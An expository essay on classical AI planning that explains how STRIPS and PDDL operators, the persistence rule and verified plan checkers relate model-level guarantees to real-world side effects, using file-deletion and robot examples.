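# Unmodeled side effects of actions in symbolic planning, and what a guarantee about the model says about the world

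## What does a planner know about the effects of an action?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner is a program that takes descriptions of the present situation, the available actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The best-known early planner, STRIPS, planned for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes Shakey as a cart about the size of a small refrigerator that pushed large boxes from room to room. The STRIPS way of describing actions became the basis of most planning research for many years.

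A symbolic planner of this kind never tries an action out while it plans. It predicts the effects of each action from a written description and a few conventions for interpreting what the description omits. People who write these descriptions include the effects they think of, but executing the action can change other things too. A plan with a correct safety proof can therefore cause damage that the proof doesn't account for.

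### States, operators and plans

A planner's domain model is its full description of the facts that can hold and the actions that can change them. The model's author writes it using predicates (such as "at"), objects (such as "box1" and location "b") and action names. Applying a predicate to objects gives a fact, such as at(box1, b), and a fact whose truth can change is called a fluent. A state is a set of fluents, where those in the set are true and all others are false.

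The model describes an action with an operator, which has preconditions that must hold in a state before the operator can apply there, an add list of fluents that become true, and a delete list of fluents that become false. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, give the example of push(k, m, n), in which the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. The preconditions are that the robot and the object are both at m. The delete list contains those two facts, and the add list contains the facts that the robot and the object are at n. Since the letters can stand for any object and any places, push(k, m, n) is a schema that covers many operators. Aiello and Georgievski consider a schema for loading a container onto a truck at some location, which covers 45 million operators when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

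Applying an operator o to a state s is a small piece of set arithmetic:

s′ = (s \ del(o)) ∪ add(o)

A planner computes the result of applying an operator by removing the facts on the operator's delete list from the old state, then adding the facts on its add list. A goal is a condition on states. A plan is a sequence of operators that ends in a state where the goal holds, and each operator's preconditions must hold in the state produced by the operators before it.

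Planners commonly read all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee designed for a 1998 planning competition and which Fox and Long, in *PDDL2.1*, call a community standard. A PDDL model consists of a domain description, which holds the predicates and operators, and a problem description, which holds the objects, initial state and goal, so one domain can serve many problems. PDDL has no separate delete list; the author writes "not at(box1, b)" among the effects, which removes the fact from the state just as a delete list would. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain and to leave out advice on how to search. "Physics" overstates what a domain description captures, and Fox and Long remark that any model of a physical system makes simplifying assumptions.

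### What the author leaves out

Two conventions fill the gaps. The first is the closed-world assumption, under which any fact not listed as true in a state is false. PDDL applies it to the initial state unless the author declares otherwise. In an example Fox and Long use to introduce the language, the problem description has a line allowing a car to drive from Paris to Berlin but none for the drive from Berlin to Paris. PDDL does not infer that roads run both ways, so in that model the car cannot return by the same route.

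Under this closed-world assumption, deleting a fact from the state makes it false. Deletion had a weaker meaning in the original STRIPS, which stored a state as a collection of logical formulas. Fikes and Nilsson put formulas that *might* no longer be true on the delete list, and deleting a formula withdrew it without asserting its opposite.

The second convention governs change, and it matters more for side effects. Any fluent that an operator does not mention among its effects keeps its value. Fikes and Nilsson call this persistence rule the "STRIPS assumption" in their retrospective. The formula above already contains it, because whatever is in s and not in del(o) remains in s′. Ghallab and colleagues carried the rule over into PDDL.

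It was adopted for economy. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note on the same program, compare their plan with a system by their colleague Cordell Green, which needed an explicit axiom for everything an action left alone, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. The system might have to prove such things again after every step it considered. Researchers call the difficulty of specifying what an action does not affect the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes observed that a single action typically leaves most facts untouched, so they proposed to name only the facts it does affect and to assume that the others still hold. The observation is surely right for a robot among boxes, but the rule goes much further. It treats every unnamed fact as unchanged, so whoever describes the action and forgets an effect has asserted that the effect does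 not occur.

Fikes and Nilsson describe a case of this. Their operator for driving from one place to another has two parameters, the start and the destination. Driving also tends to turn the robot, so they point out that the delete list has to remove whatever fact recorded the direction it was facing. If that entry is missing, the model implies, under the persistence rule, that the robot still faces the way it did before, rather than leaving its heading unspecified.

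Another example in the same paper depends on the rule, though the paper does not point this out. Three boxes stand at places b, c and d, and the goal is to gather them in one place. STRIPS finds a four-step plan that pushes the second box and then the third to b, where the first already stands. Neither push's description mentions the first box, so in the model it is still at b at the end, as the goal requires. The operator's author never had to consider whether a real box would stay put while a robot pushed two others onto its spot.

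A modeler can describe an action's indirect effects when they think of them. The PDDL manual opens with a problem in which a person wants a briefcase and a dictionary at the office, while a paycheck that starts inside the briefcase stays at home. The operator for moving the briefcase has a clause that also moves everything inside it, so a valid plan has to take the paycheck out first. If that clause is removed and the goal is only to have the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home, a single move achieves the goal in the model, but the real paycheck goes to the office. Moving the paycheck is a side effect, which is a change that an action causes and that was not part of the goal, whether or not the model describes it. The planner can detect and avoid this side effect only when the model includes the clause.

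### The operator and the action routine

When a planner moves a briefcase to the office, it changes only a symbolic description. In a 1971 footnote, Fikes and Nilsson distinguished operators, which the planner applies to world models during planning, from action routines, which are programs that make the robot do something when executed. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described each operator as a model of an action and the states along a plan as representing "hypothetical worlds".

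A planner can use an operator even if the robot has no routine for carrying it out. One of the three test problems of 1971 was to turn on a light whose switch was out of Shakey's reach. STRIPS solved it in six steps: go to a box, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it again, and turn on the light. The first climb is pointless, and Fikes and Nilsson admit that the solution is not optimal. The push requires the robot to be next to the box. The first step established that fact, and it still holds in the model at the fourth step only because neither climbing operator has it on its delete list. The plan is correct by every test available to the planner. Yet Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge in another footnote that the robot of the time could not climb boxes or turn on light switches, which did not affect the proof.

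That case is harmless because nobody could have executed the plan. More often, a routine exists that produces the effects the operator lists but may also have others.

### Two files on a disk

Suppose a planner has to clear a disk without losing any data. Its domain model has two predicates: exists(f), meaning that file f is on the disk, and copied(f), meaning that f has a copy. (In PDDL the first would need another name, because "exists" is the keyword for "there is".) The model also has two operator schemas.

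| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy(f) | exists(f) | copied(f) | nothing |
| delete(f) | exists(f), copied(f) | nothing | exists(f) |

The action routines behind them are whatever commands the computer runs to copy and to delete a file.

Initially there are two files, a and b, and only a has a copy. The initial state therefore lists exists(a), exists(b) and copied(a), and the closed-world assumption makes copied(b) false. The goal is that neither file exists on the disk. The planner must also respect an invariant, a condition that has to hold in every state a plan passes through. Here the invariant is that every file exists or has a copy, written exists(f) ∨ copied(f) for every f.

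The PDDL manual, by Ghallab and colleagues, contains nearly the same condition. Its example of a safety constraint forbids a software robot to delete files that lack a backup on tape. This constraint is looser in one respect, because a plan may violate it midway as long as the condition holds again by the end. That makes no difference for the two files, because no operator restores a deleted file and copy(f) needs the file to exist, so a plan cannot recover a file it deleted without a backup. According to *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the field's main conference, the 2000 competition dropped safety constraints from its subset of the language. ICAPS notes elsewhere that a later version, PDDL3, has constraints on the whole course of a plan.

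The planner cannot begin with delete(b) because its precondition, copied(b), is initially false. One valid plan is copy(b), delete(a), delete(b), which passes through four states.

| State | exists(a) | copied(a) | exists(b) | copied(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | true | true | true | false |
| After copy(b) | true | true | true | true |
| After delete(a) | false | true | true | true |
| After delete(b) | false | true | false | true |

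Each operator's preconditions hold in the row above it. Neither file exists in the last row, so the goal is met. The invariant holds in every row because a always has a copy, and b exists until the final step, by which time it has a copy too.

A stronger result holds for every plan built from these operators. Within the model, no such plan can lose a file if it starts in a state where the invariant holds. Copying makes nothing false, so it cannot break the invariant. Deleting f makes exists(f) false, but it requires copied(f) to be true, and no operator makes copied(f) false. The invariant therefore holds after one step and, by induction, after any number of steps.

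The table's three rows below the start have twelve entries in total. Three are effects that the author wrote down: copied(b) becomes true, exists(a) becomes false, and exists(b) becomes false. The other nine come from the persistence rule, and the proof needs all of them. Since delete(a) does not mention copied(b), the copy of b is still there when delete(b) requires it, and still there at the end, when it is all that keeps b from being lost. Since delete(b) does not mention copied(a), the copy of a remains after b is removed. The goal also depends on the rule, because a has to stay deleted while the planner deletes b. The share of entries that come from the rule grows with the number of files. With a hundred files, the two schemas yield 200 operators and 200 fluents, and each operator states one effect and implies that the other 199 fluents do not change.

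In the invariant, "every file" means only the files that the problem description names, here a and b. Under the semantics that Fox and Long give for PDDL, "for all" expands into a conjunction over the named objects. If the disk holds a third file that the description omits, the invariant does not cover it.

The planner has a model-level guarantee, which is a proof that the plan reaches its goal and keeps its invariant according to the domain model. In 1972, Fikes and his colleagues moved from the model to the world by writing that executing the corresponding actions would "presumably" accomplish the task. Two decades later, Fikes and Nilsson recalled that when Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the predicted one because of faults in the world model, the robot's effectors or both. On the two-file disk, the commands behind copy and delete will do whatever they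 do to the copy of b, whether or not an operator mentions it.

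## Why can the author of a domain not list every effect?

If the delete command on the two-file disk also does something to the copy of b, the author should add that effect to the operator, but can do so only if they know about it. Researchers who describe actions in formal logic have tried since the 1960s to write such descriptions properly, and they distinguish three problems. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing out every case. The ramification problem is how to capture an action's indirect effects. The qualification problem is how to state everything that could prevent an action from working. All three have workable solutions, at least in restricted settings, but each solution starts from what the author already knows about the domain, so none can supply an effect the author is unaware of.

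### Stating what does not change

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, by Murray Shanahan, illustrates it with two rules. An object has colour c after someone paints it c, and it is at position p after someone moves it to p. Suppose object A is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. We expect A to be blue and in the garden. The two rules imply only that A is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. Brachman and Levesque (2003) likewise observe in their textbook that if no effect rule for an action mentions a fluent, nothing follows about that fluent after the action.

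The direct fix is to add "frame axioms", the explicit statements of what an action does not change that Cordell Green's system needed. Most actions change few properties, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost MN frame axioms. The disk with a hundred files needs 200 × 199, or 39,800. An author can shorten the list with variables ("deleting one file does not affect whether another exists"), but each new kind of action still needs a statement for nearly every predicate.

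The persistence rule gets rid of all this by convention. But Lespérance points out in *Reasoning about Action and the Frame Problem* that the STRIPS approach breaks down when the state description is incomplete. Logicians wanted a solution that would also work with partial information, and Raymond Reiter found a popular one. His method combines all the ways actions can change a single fluent into one formula, called the fluent's successor state axiom.

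Brachman and Levesque (2005), in their lecture slides, start from three facts about breaking things. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, an exploding bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and repairing an object makes it whole again. Write Broken(x, s) for "x is broken in situation s", and do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in s. Reiter's method then gives:

Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡ (Fragile(x) ∧ ∃r a = drop(r, x)) ∨ ∃b (NextTo(b, x, s) ∧ a = explode(b)) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬∃r a = repair(r, x))

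In words, x is broken after an action exactly when someone r has just dropped it and it is fragile, or a bomb b next to it has just exploded, or it was broken already and nobody has just repaired it. Any action that the formula does not name leaves the fluent as it was, so no frame axioms are necessary. The disk needs two such formulas, however many files it holds:

exists(f, do(a, s)) ≡ exists(f, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(f)

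copied(f, do(a, s)) ≡ copied(f, s) ∨ a = copy(f)

These replace the 39,800 statements. They also add to the original effect rules, which go in only one direction, such as *if* someone drops a fragile object, it is broken. The sign ≡ adds the converse, that if an object is broken afterwards, one of the listed things must be the reason. Brachman and Levesque call this a "completeness assumption", because it assumes that the effect rules cover "all the conditions under which an action a changes the value" of the fluent.

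Suppose the author forgot that stepping on a vase breaks it, and let a be the action of stepping on an intact vase. Nobody has dropped the vase, no bomb has exploded, and the vase was not already broken, so all three conditions in the axiom are false and the axiom implies that the vase is still intact. The effect rules alone would not have settled whether it broke. The completeness assumption has turned a gap in the author's knowledge into a false conclusion, and further reasoning cannot expose the error because the axioms contain no contradiction. An author who knows that stepping on a vase breaks it will add a fourth condition to the formula. Both formulas are logically consistent, so someone has to look at the vase to find out which is true.

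Another family of solutions makes persistence a default that an author can override later. Classical logic can't accommodate a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Shanahan's example of an exception is an object that changes colour because someone moves it into a pot of paint. In "non-monotonic" logics, adding such a fact can remove a conclusion, so the author doesn't have to rewrite the theory. But someone still has to add the fact about the paint, and until then the default conclusion is that the object keeps its colour.

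A solution to the frame problem does not ensure that the list of effects is right, because that question belongs to neither the representational nor the inferential side of the problem. Shanahan considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved". *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) more specifically credits successor state axioms with solving the representational side. That leaves the inferential side, which Lespérance defines as the problem of computing efficiently which facts persist.

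### Deriving indirect effects

Many missing effects are indirect and hard to foresee, even for someone who understands the action. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) traces the consequences of flipping a switch. The switch is part of a circuit, so a light goes out. Someone in the dark room then runs into a chair, and the chair falls into a television set, which implodes and triggers the fire alarm. Which of these events count as effects of the action is also unclear. Thielscher's informal guideline is that one step should cover everything that happens until somebody has a chance to intervene, for instance by catching the chair.

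The author of a domain could try to write every indirect effect into the action descriptions. Thielscher counts the rules this requires when one master switch is part of n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. The effect of flipping the master switch depends on the position of every other switch, so the author needs a separate plain STRIPS-like rule for each combination of positions. That makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Conditional clauses, like the one in the PDDL manual that moves the contents along with the briefcase, reduce the number of rules, but the author has to remember to add the right clause to every action that moves a briefcase.

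The alternative is to describe the mechanism once and let a program derive the indirect effects. One way to do this is with a state constraint, a condition that holds in every possible state of the domain whichever action came before. (An invariant, like the one on the disk, is a demand on plans. A state constraint is a supposed fact about how the world works.) Thielscher's smallest example has a battery, a bulb and two switches, and the bulb is on exactly when both switches are closed:

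sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light

At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the bulb is off. Someone then closes switch 1. The constraint forbids the bulb from being off while both switches are closed, so another fluent has to change as well. The bulb could come on, or switch 2 could open by itself and the bulb could stay off. Both outcomes satisfy the constraint, and a preference for the smallest change doesn't decide between them, since each changes one fluent besides switch 1.

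The constraint lacks a direction of causation. Thielscher therefore adds causal relationships, such as "closing switch 1 causes the light to come on if switch 2 is closed". A program computes the action's direct effect, then applies causal relationships one at a time to the provisional result until the state satisfies the constraints again. Each new effect can trigger further ones, so short local statements can produce chains of any length. For the ten circuits, 40 causal relationships replace the 2,048 rules.

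The author does not have to write those 40 by hand, because Thielscher's procedure generates them from the constraints and "influence information", a list of which fluents can affect which others. In the small circuit, the list has two entries, one for each switch's influence on the light. For each way of violating the constraint, the procedure keeps only the repairs that the list permits. If switch 1 has just closed, switch 2 is closed and the light is off, the procedure may change the light but not switch 2, because the list has an entry from switch 1 to the light and none from one switch to the other.

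Another of his examples shows how much the prediction depends on that list. In it, a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both be closed, and closing one pushes the other open. The jump that was absurd in the first circuit is the correct prediction here. Nothing in the logic distinguishes the two cases, so the author has to know about the spring.

*Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) describes a program that brings such methods to planning. Lin objects that STRIPS requires the author to enumerate every effect, which he calls "a difficult if not impossible task for complex domains". In a large C program, for example, changing the value of one pointer also changes the values of all pointers to the same memory location. Anyone can state this principle, but few people could list the affected pointers. In Lin's system, an author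 writes the direct effects and a set of domain rules, such as that a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is. The system works out the remaining effects and produces both successor state axioms and STRIPS-style add and delete lists. For moving a block from one block to another, the author writes only that the block is now on its new support. The system derives the deletion of the old fact from the rule that a block can be on only one other block. Fikes and Nilsson had to remember to write this kind of deletion themselves for the direction Shakey was facing.

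A program like Lin's helps with omitted effects. Suppose the backup program on the two-file disk saves space by storing some copies as links to the original. The author adds a fluent for links and a rule that a linked copy is lost when its original is lost. The program would then find the effect missing from delete(f) and from any other operator that removes files. The author still has to think of each mechanism, but not of each effect.

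Thielscher wants a set of causal relationships to cover "all conceivable indirect effects", but concedes in a footnote that "conceivable" can only mean derivable from the constraints. If the author supplied no knowledge hinting at an effect, one cannot expect to derive it. Lin suggests checking the derived effects against one's expectations, and takes agreement as a good indication that the rules are right. This check will catch a badly written rule, but it is much weaker when the author doesn't know that an effect exists. An author who has never heard of linked copies expects the copy to survive, and the derived effects will match that expectation.

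### Listing what can go wrong

A constraint sometimes blocks an action instead of adding an effect to it. In an example from Thielscher (1997), a constraint says that a walking turkey must be alive. Shooting a walking turkey kills it and, as an indirect effect, stops it from walking. But enticing a dead turkey to walk does not revive it, so the right conclusion is that the action cannot succeed. The constraint therefore implies a precondition for enticing that nobody wrote down, which is that the turkey must be alive.

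Most unwritten preconditions do not follow from any constraint in the model. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) uses the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A modeler can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and McCarthy remarks that anyone will still be able to think of another.

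Checking every condition before acting does not work either. The standard example is a car that will not start because there is a potato in the tail pipe. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, asks how a driver who has checked the pipe can be sure that nobody blocks it while he walks to the front door. A planner that had to prove such conditions would never start a car, so it has to assume them and drop the assumption when there is evidence against it.

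McCarthy calls his version of this reasoning circumscription. The domain's author states that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. Circumscription then adds the conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If those facts don't imply a leak or a missing oar, the program concludes that the boat is usable. This is another completeness assumption, this time about obstacles, and McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account.

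McCarthy also explains why the assumption seems natural. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a dunce who proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody has said there isn't one. When told the intended solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. These objections are annoying because, by convention, nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what the text mentions or implies. Someone who met these six people on a real river bank could not rely on that convention. McCarthy concludes that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles, "while in life it is a rule of conjecture".

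As in a puzzle, the conventions of a PDDL planning problem make the planner's conclusions valid by stipulation, but those conclusions become conjectures again when somebody executes the plan. Attaching probabilities would not remove the difficulty. McCarthy replies that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider possibilities such as sea monsters, so they usually never set up the range of possibilities to which probabilities would apply. People have to think of a possibility, such as a leak, before they can assign it even a low probability.

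Even when the author has thought of an obstacle, assuming by default that it is absent can prevent a correct prediction. Thielscher describes a robot that can move blocks and can glue a block to the table. After the robot glues a block down, it should be unable to move it. But a program that simply assumes as little abnormality as possible cannot predict this, because it can also suppose that the glue was unusable and the block can still be moved. Each account contains one abnormality, either the immovable block or the bad glue, so the program has no reason to prefer the first. Thielscher's repair resembles his treatment of the switches. The program assumes away abnormalities that have no cause and accepts the immovable block because the gluing explains it, which again requires the author to supply the causal knowledge.

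### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 saves the battery from the room by pulling the wagon out before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew the bomb was there but had not realized that pulling out the wagon would bring it along.

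So R1 had a term for the bomb and a stored fact about where it was. It had inferred that moving the wagon would move the battery on it, but not that it would also move the bomb. One general rule, that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, would have covered both. R1's failure was one of inference, which methods like Lin's address. If the designers had never told R1 that there was a bomb on the wagon, no inference from its stored facts would have saved it.

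The designers in the story conclude that the next robot, R1D1, should deduce the side effects of its plans. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has just started to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. Their next model, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes again.

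A STRIPS planner avoids R1D1's problem because, under the persistence rule, it spends no time on the colour of the walls. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and Shanahan gives an example of how it can fail. A robot takes a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard and updates the cup's position. Because the robot's goal had nothing to do with spoons, its database still places the spoon in the cupboard. The strategy avoids R1D1's useless proofs but repeats R1's mistake unless the domain's author has accounted for objects inside cups.

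Dennett attributed the failures of all three robots to the frame problem, knowing that this stretched the term. McCarthy and Hayes had used it for a narrow problem about representation. Dennett used it for what Hayes called "the whole pudding", the problem of how any agent that plans ahead uses the right parts of its knowledge in time. He argued that solving the narrow problem might only move a deeper difficulty elsewhere, and that the deeper difficulty would then deserve the name.

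In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) disagreed with Dennett mainly about what to call the problem. He proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he thought non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved. He liked McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the general problem of expressing facts about the consequences of actions and events.

McCarthy's usage is safer, if only because it keeps people from reading "the frame problem is solved" as "planners know what their actions do". But Dennett's suspicion that difficulties are merely moved elsewhere fits the successor state axiom well. The axiom spares the domain's author from stating non-effects by requiring a complete list of effects. McCarthy's comments explain how such lists come to be any good. Programs like STRIPS work, when they do, because the collection of facts they are given "is debugged".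 People run the system, see it go wrong and correct the facts. Such programs are also unstable, since a system that has drawn only true conclusions may start to draw false ones when someone adds another true fact. Debugging is a reasonable way to develop a robot that pushes boxes, but it is dangerous where the first error sets off a bomb.

In his account of the wider problem, Shanahan leaves open how a robot could ever determine that it had revised all its beliefs to match the consequences of an action. Until it can, it cannot safely assume that everything else has stayed the same. Looking only for the relevant consequences does not help much, because relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it matters that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, but the patch of shelf the cup was covering matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard. A defender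 of the classical approach can point to its successes, but critics reply that these came in small domains where somebody had fixed the relevant facts in advance.

The persistence rule relies on the observation that most actions leave most facts unchanged. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a further objection to this observation. He defined any particle in the universe as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a fact about every particle. The example is deliberately silly, and Shanahan notes that the effect is easy to state concisely in logic. But it shows that most facts stay the same only under a suitable choice of predicates, which the author of a domain makes before writing any operator.

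### Missed harm and failed actions

The three problems lead to different kinds of accident. When an author leaves out a direct effect, or the rule from which an indirect one would follow, the plan can run as intended and still cause damage that checking the goal alone would not reveal. R1 did get its battery out of the room. In the disk example, delete(a) and delete(b) both succeed and the goal is met, but the linked copies disappear along with the originals.

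When an operator is missing a precondition, the action can fail to have the effects the operator lists. Thielscher, in his paper on qualification, separates two cases. A "strong" qualification makes the action impossible, as when the robot's gripper is stuck. Under a "weak" one, the robot performs the action but gets other results, such as when the gripper drops the block or the tower collapses under the extra weight. The weak case is worse for safety because an expected effect does not occur and an unexpected one may occur instead.

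Even a strong qualification can cause harm through later steps in the plan. Suppose the backup disk is full when the system executes copy(b), so the command writes nothing. The failure itself destroys no data, but copied(b) is now true in the model, and that is all delete(b) requires. Unless something detects the failure and stops the plan, the system then deletes the only copy of b.

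## When does a proof about a plan hold in the world?

When the backup disk is full and copy(b) writes nothing, the planner's description of the files becomes false, and every later step relies on that description. In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1986), Vladimir Lifschitz showed that the planner's description stays true to the end of a plan if the initial description is true and every operator in the plan is sound, meaning that it describes its action correctly.

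### Sound operators

While a system carries out a plan, the planner's list of facts and the disk both change, each by its own rules. *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (McCarthy, 1985) introduced a notation that helps distinguish them. In it, db(p, s) means that proposition p is in the database for situation s, and a single axiom restates the STRIPS rule for updating the database. A second predicate, holds(p, s), means that p is true in s, and a further axiom, db(p, s) ⊃ holds(p, s), connects the two. McCarthy wanted the second predicate mainly so that preconditions could be compound formulas, but the notation also shows that the STRIPS rule itself is only about the database. Lifschitz's conditions ensure that whatever is in the database still holds after each action.

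To state them exactly, let w be a state of the world, such as the disk with everything on it, and let F(w) be the set of fluents that are true in w. An action is a function f that takes each state in which the action is possible to the state that results. An operator o is sound relative to f if the following is true of every state w in which o's preconditions hold:

- The action is possible in w, so there is a resulting state f(w).
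- Every fluent on o's add list is true in f(w).
- Every fluent on o's delete list is false in f(w), unless it is on the add list too.
- Every other fluent has the same value in f(w) as in w.

The last three conditions amount to one equation:

F(f(w)) = (F(w) \ del(o)) ∪ add(o)

The right-hand side is the next state the planner predicts using set arithmetic. The left-hand side is the state someone would observe in the world after carrying out the action. An operator is sound if the two always agree.

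For delete(a) on the two-file disk, soundness means that whenever a exists and has a copy, the real command works, removes a, and leaves b and both copies unchanged. With a hundred files there are 200 fluents, and the preconditions of a delete operator fix only two of them. Soundness is then a claim about 2¹⁹⁸ combinations of fluents, each of which may correspond to many conditions of the real disk. A single test can show that an operator is unsound, but showing that it is sound requires understanding how the command works, because no feasible number of tests could cover every case.

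A sound operator's preconditions must be sufficient for the command to work as modeled, but they can be stricter than the command requires. For example, a delete command runs whether or not the file has a copy, but a modeler may add the precondition copied(f) to keep files safe. Soundness concerns only states in which the preconditions hold, so it implies nothing about what the command does to a file without a copy. It also does not cover effects on anything for which the model has no fluent.

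These conditions follow *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018), which extends Lifschitz's definition to allow negation in preconditions. A plan may then rely on a fact being false, so the definition has to track false facts as well as true ones. In the disk example, the invariant is that each file exists or has a copy, so it is enough that every fact in the planner's description is true. The goal is that neither file exists, which requires that any file missing from the description also be missing from the disk.

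### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a planner accepts the plan o₁, …, oₙ. It starts from the description M₀ and computes the descriptions M₁, …, Mₙ. Let w₀ be the real initial state. Lifschitz's theorem, in this notation, is:

If F(w₀) = M₀ and every operator in the plan is sound relative to its action, then the system can carry out all n actions in order, and the resulting state wₙ satisfies F(wₙ) = Mₙ.

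The proof is by induction on the length of the plan. A plan with no steps changes neither the world nor the description, so the description is still true.

Now take a plan with n steps, and assume that the theorem holds for all plans with n − 1 steps. The planner accepted o₁, so its preconditions hold in M₀. Since M₀ is a true description of w₀, they hold in w₀ as well. Because o₁ is sound, the first action is possible, and it leads to a state w₁ with

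F(w₁) = (F(w₀) \ del(o₁)) ∪ add(o₁) = (M₀ \ del(o₁)) ∪ add(o₁) = M₁

So M₁ is true of w₁. The other n − 1 operators are all sound and form a plan that the planner accepts from M₁. By assumption the theorem holds for this shorter plan, so the system can carry out the remaining actions and Mₙ is true of wₙ.

The first few steps of a plan are themselves a plan, so the theorem also shows that the description is true after each step. Since the invariant holds in M₀, …, Mₙ, and these are true of w₀, …, wₙ, it also holds on the disk in each of those states. But the theorem covers only the moments between actions. If a routine replaces a file by erasing the old version before it writes the new one, neither version is on the disk for a short time, and no state in the sequence records this.

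Soundness also depends on the vocabulary. The instability that McCarthy saw in programs like STRIPS is an example. In his note, McCarthy credits the observation to an informal memo by Lifschitz and explains that the problem arises when someone adds a true proposition, its truth value later changes, and no operator deletes it. Suppose someone adds "the disk holds two files" to the initial description. This is true at first, but neither operator deletes it, so after delete(a) the model still describes a disk with two files, although only b remains. The commands haven't changed, but adding a fifth fluent has made operators unsound that were sound for the original four.

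Compound formulas cause similar trouble. "File a exists or file b exists" is true at the start, and the delete operators remove only single facts, so the formula would stay in the database even after both files were deleted. Lifschitz's definition therefore lets an operator add a compound formula only if it is always true. Abdulaziz and Lammich could drop this condition because their operators add and delete only simple facts.

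### What a verified plan checker delivers

Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote the definitions and the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which a small kernel checks every inference. Their entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs, is *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*. It contains a formal semantics for the STRIPS part of PDDL, a program that checks plans against that semantics, and Lifschitz's theory of soundness. The part on soundness, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, has two main theorems, and the difference between them is important for understanding what a verified plan guarantees.

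The general theorem, due to Lifschitz, assumes a "sound system". In such a system, the initial description is true of the initial state (with every unlisted fact false) and contains only simple facts, and each operator is sound relative to the action assigned to it. The assignment of actions to operators, written f, is a variable, so one can substitute any actions relative to which the operators can be proved sound. In principle, one could substitute a mathematical description of what the disk's delete command does. If the operators were proved sound under that substitution, the theorem would apply to that description of the command.

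The theorem for PDDL assumes that the planning problem is well-formed and that PDDL's rules accept the plan, but not that the operators are sound. It concludes that carrying out the actions leads to a state in which the computed description is true. A quick reader could take this for a stronger result, a proof in Isabelle that well-formed PDDL operators are always sound.

In a sense, soundness has been proved, but only for an action that Abdulaziz and Lammich construct from the operator itself. Their function pddl_opr_to_act takes an operator and a state in which its preconditions hold, applies the planner's own set arithmetic to the facts that are true in that state, and returns the result as the next state. With this action in place of f, the equation for soundness is true by definition, because the action consists of whatever the operator lists.

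Even an absurd operator can meet this requirement. Suppose the operator format(f) has the single effect that copied(f) becomes true, but the real command erases the backup disk. The operator is well formed, so it is sound relative to the action that pddl_opr_to_act builds from it. A plan that "backs up" b with format(b) satisfies the PDDL theorem, just as a plan that uses copy(b) does. The operator is not sound relative to the real command, but the theorem does not refer to that command. The states in the formalisation only assign true or false to the facts in the vocabulary.

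None of this is a flaw in the proof, because Abdulaziz and Lammich do not claim that a disk or a robot will behave as the operators describe. They present the soundness results as sanity checks on their definitions. They show that their first formulation of what it means to execute a plan agrees with a second one, based on Lifschitz's account of states and actions. A slip in formalising PDDL might have made the two disagree.

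Abdulaziz and Lammich prove that their checker accepts a plan if and only if the planning problem is well formed and the plan is valid according to the model. A user has to trust Isabelle and the definitions of "well formed" and "valid". The user also has to trust the parser that reads the PDDL files and the command-line program that displays the result, since, as Abdulaziz and Lammich point out, neither has a correctness proof.

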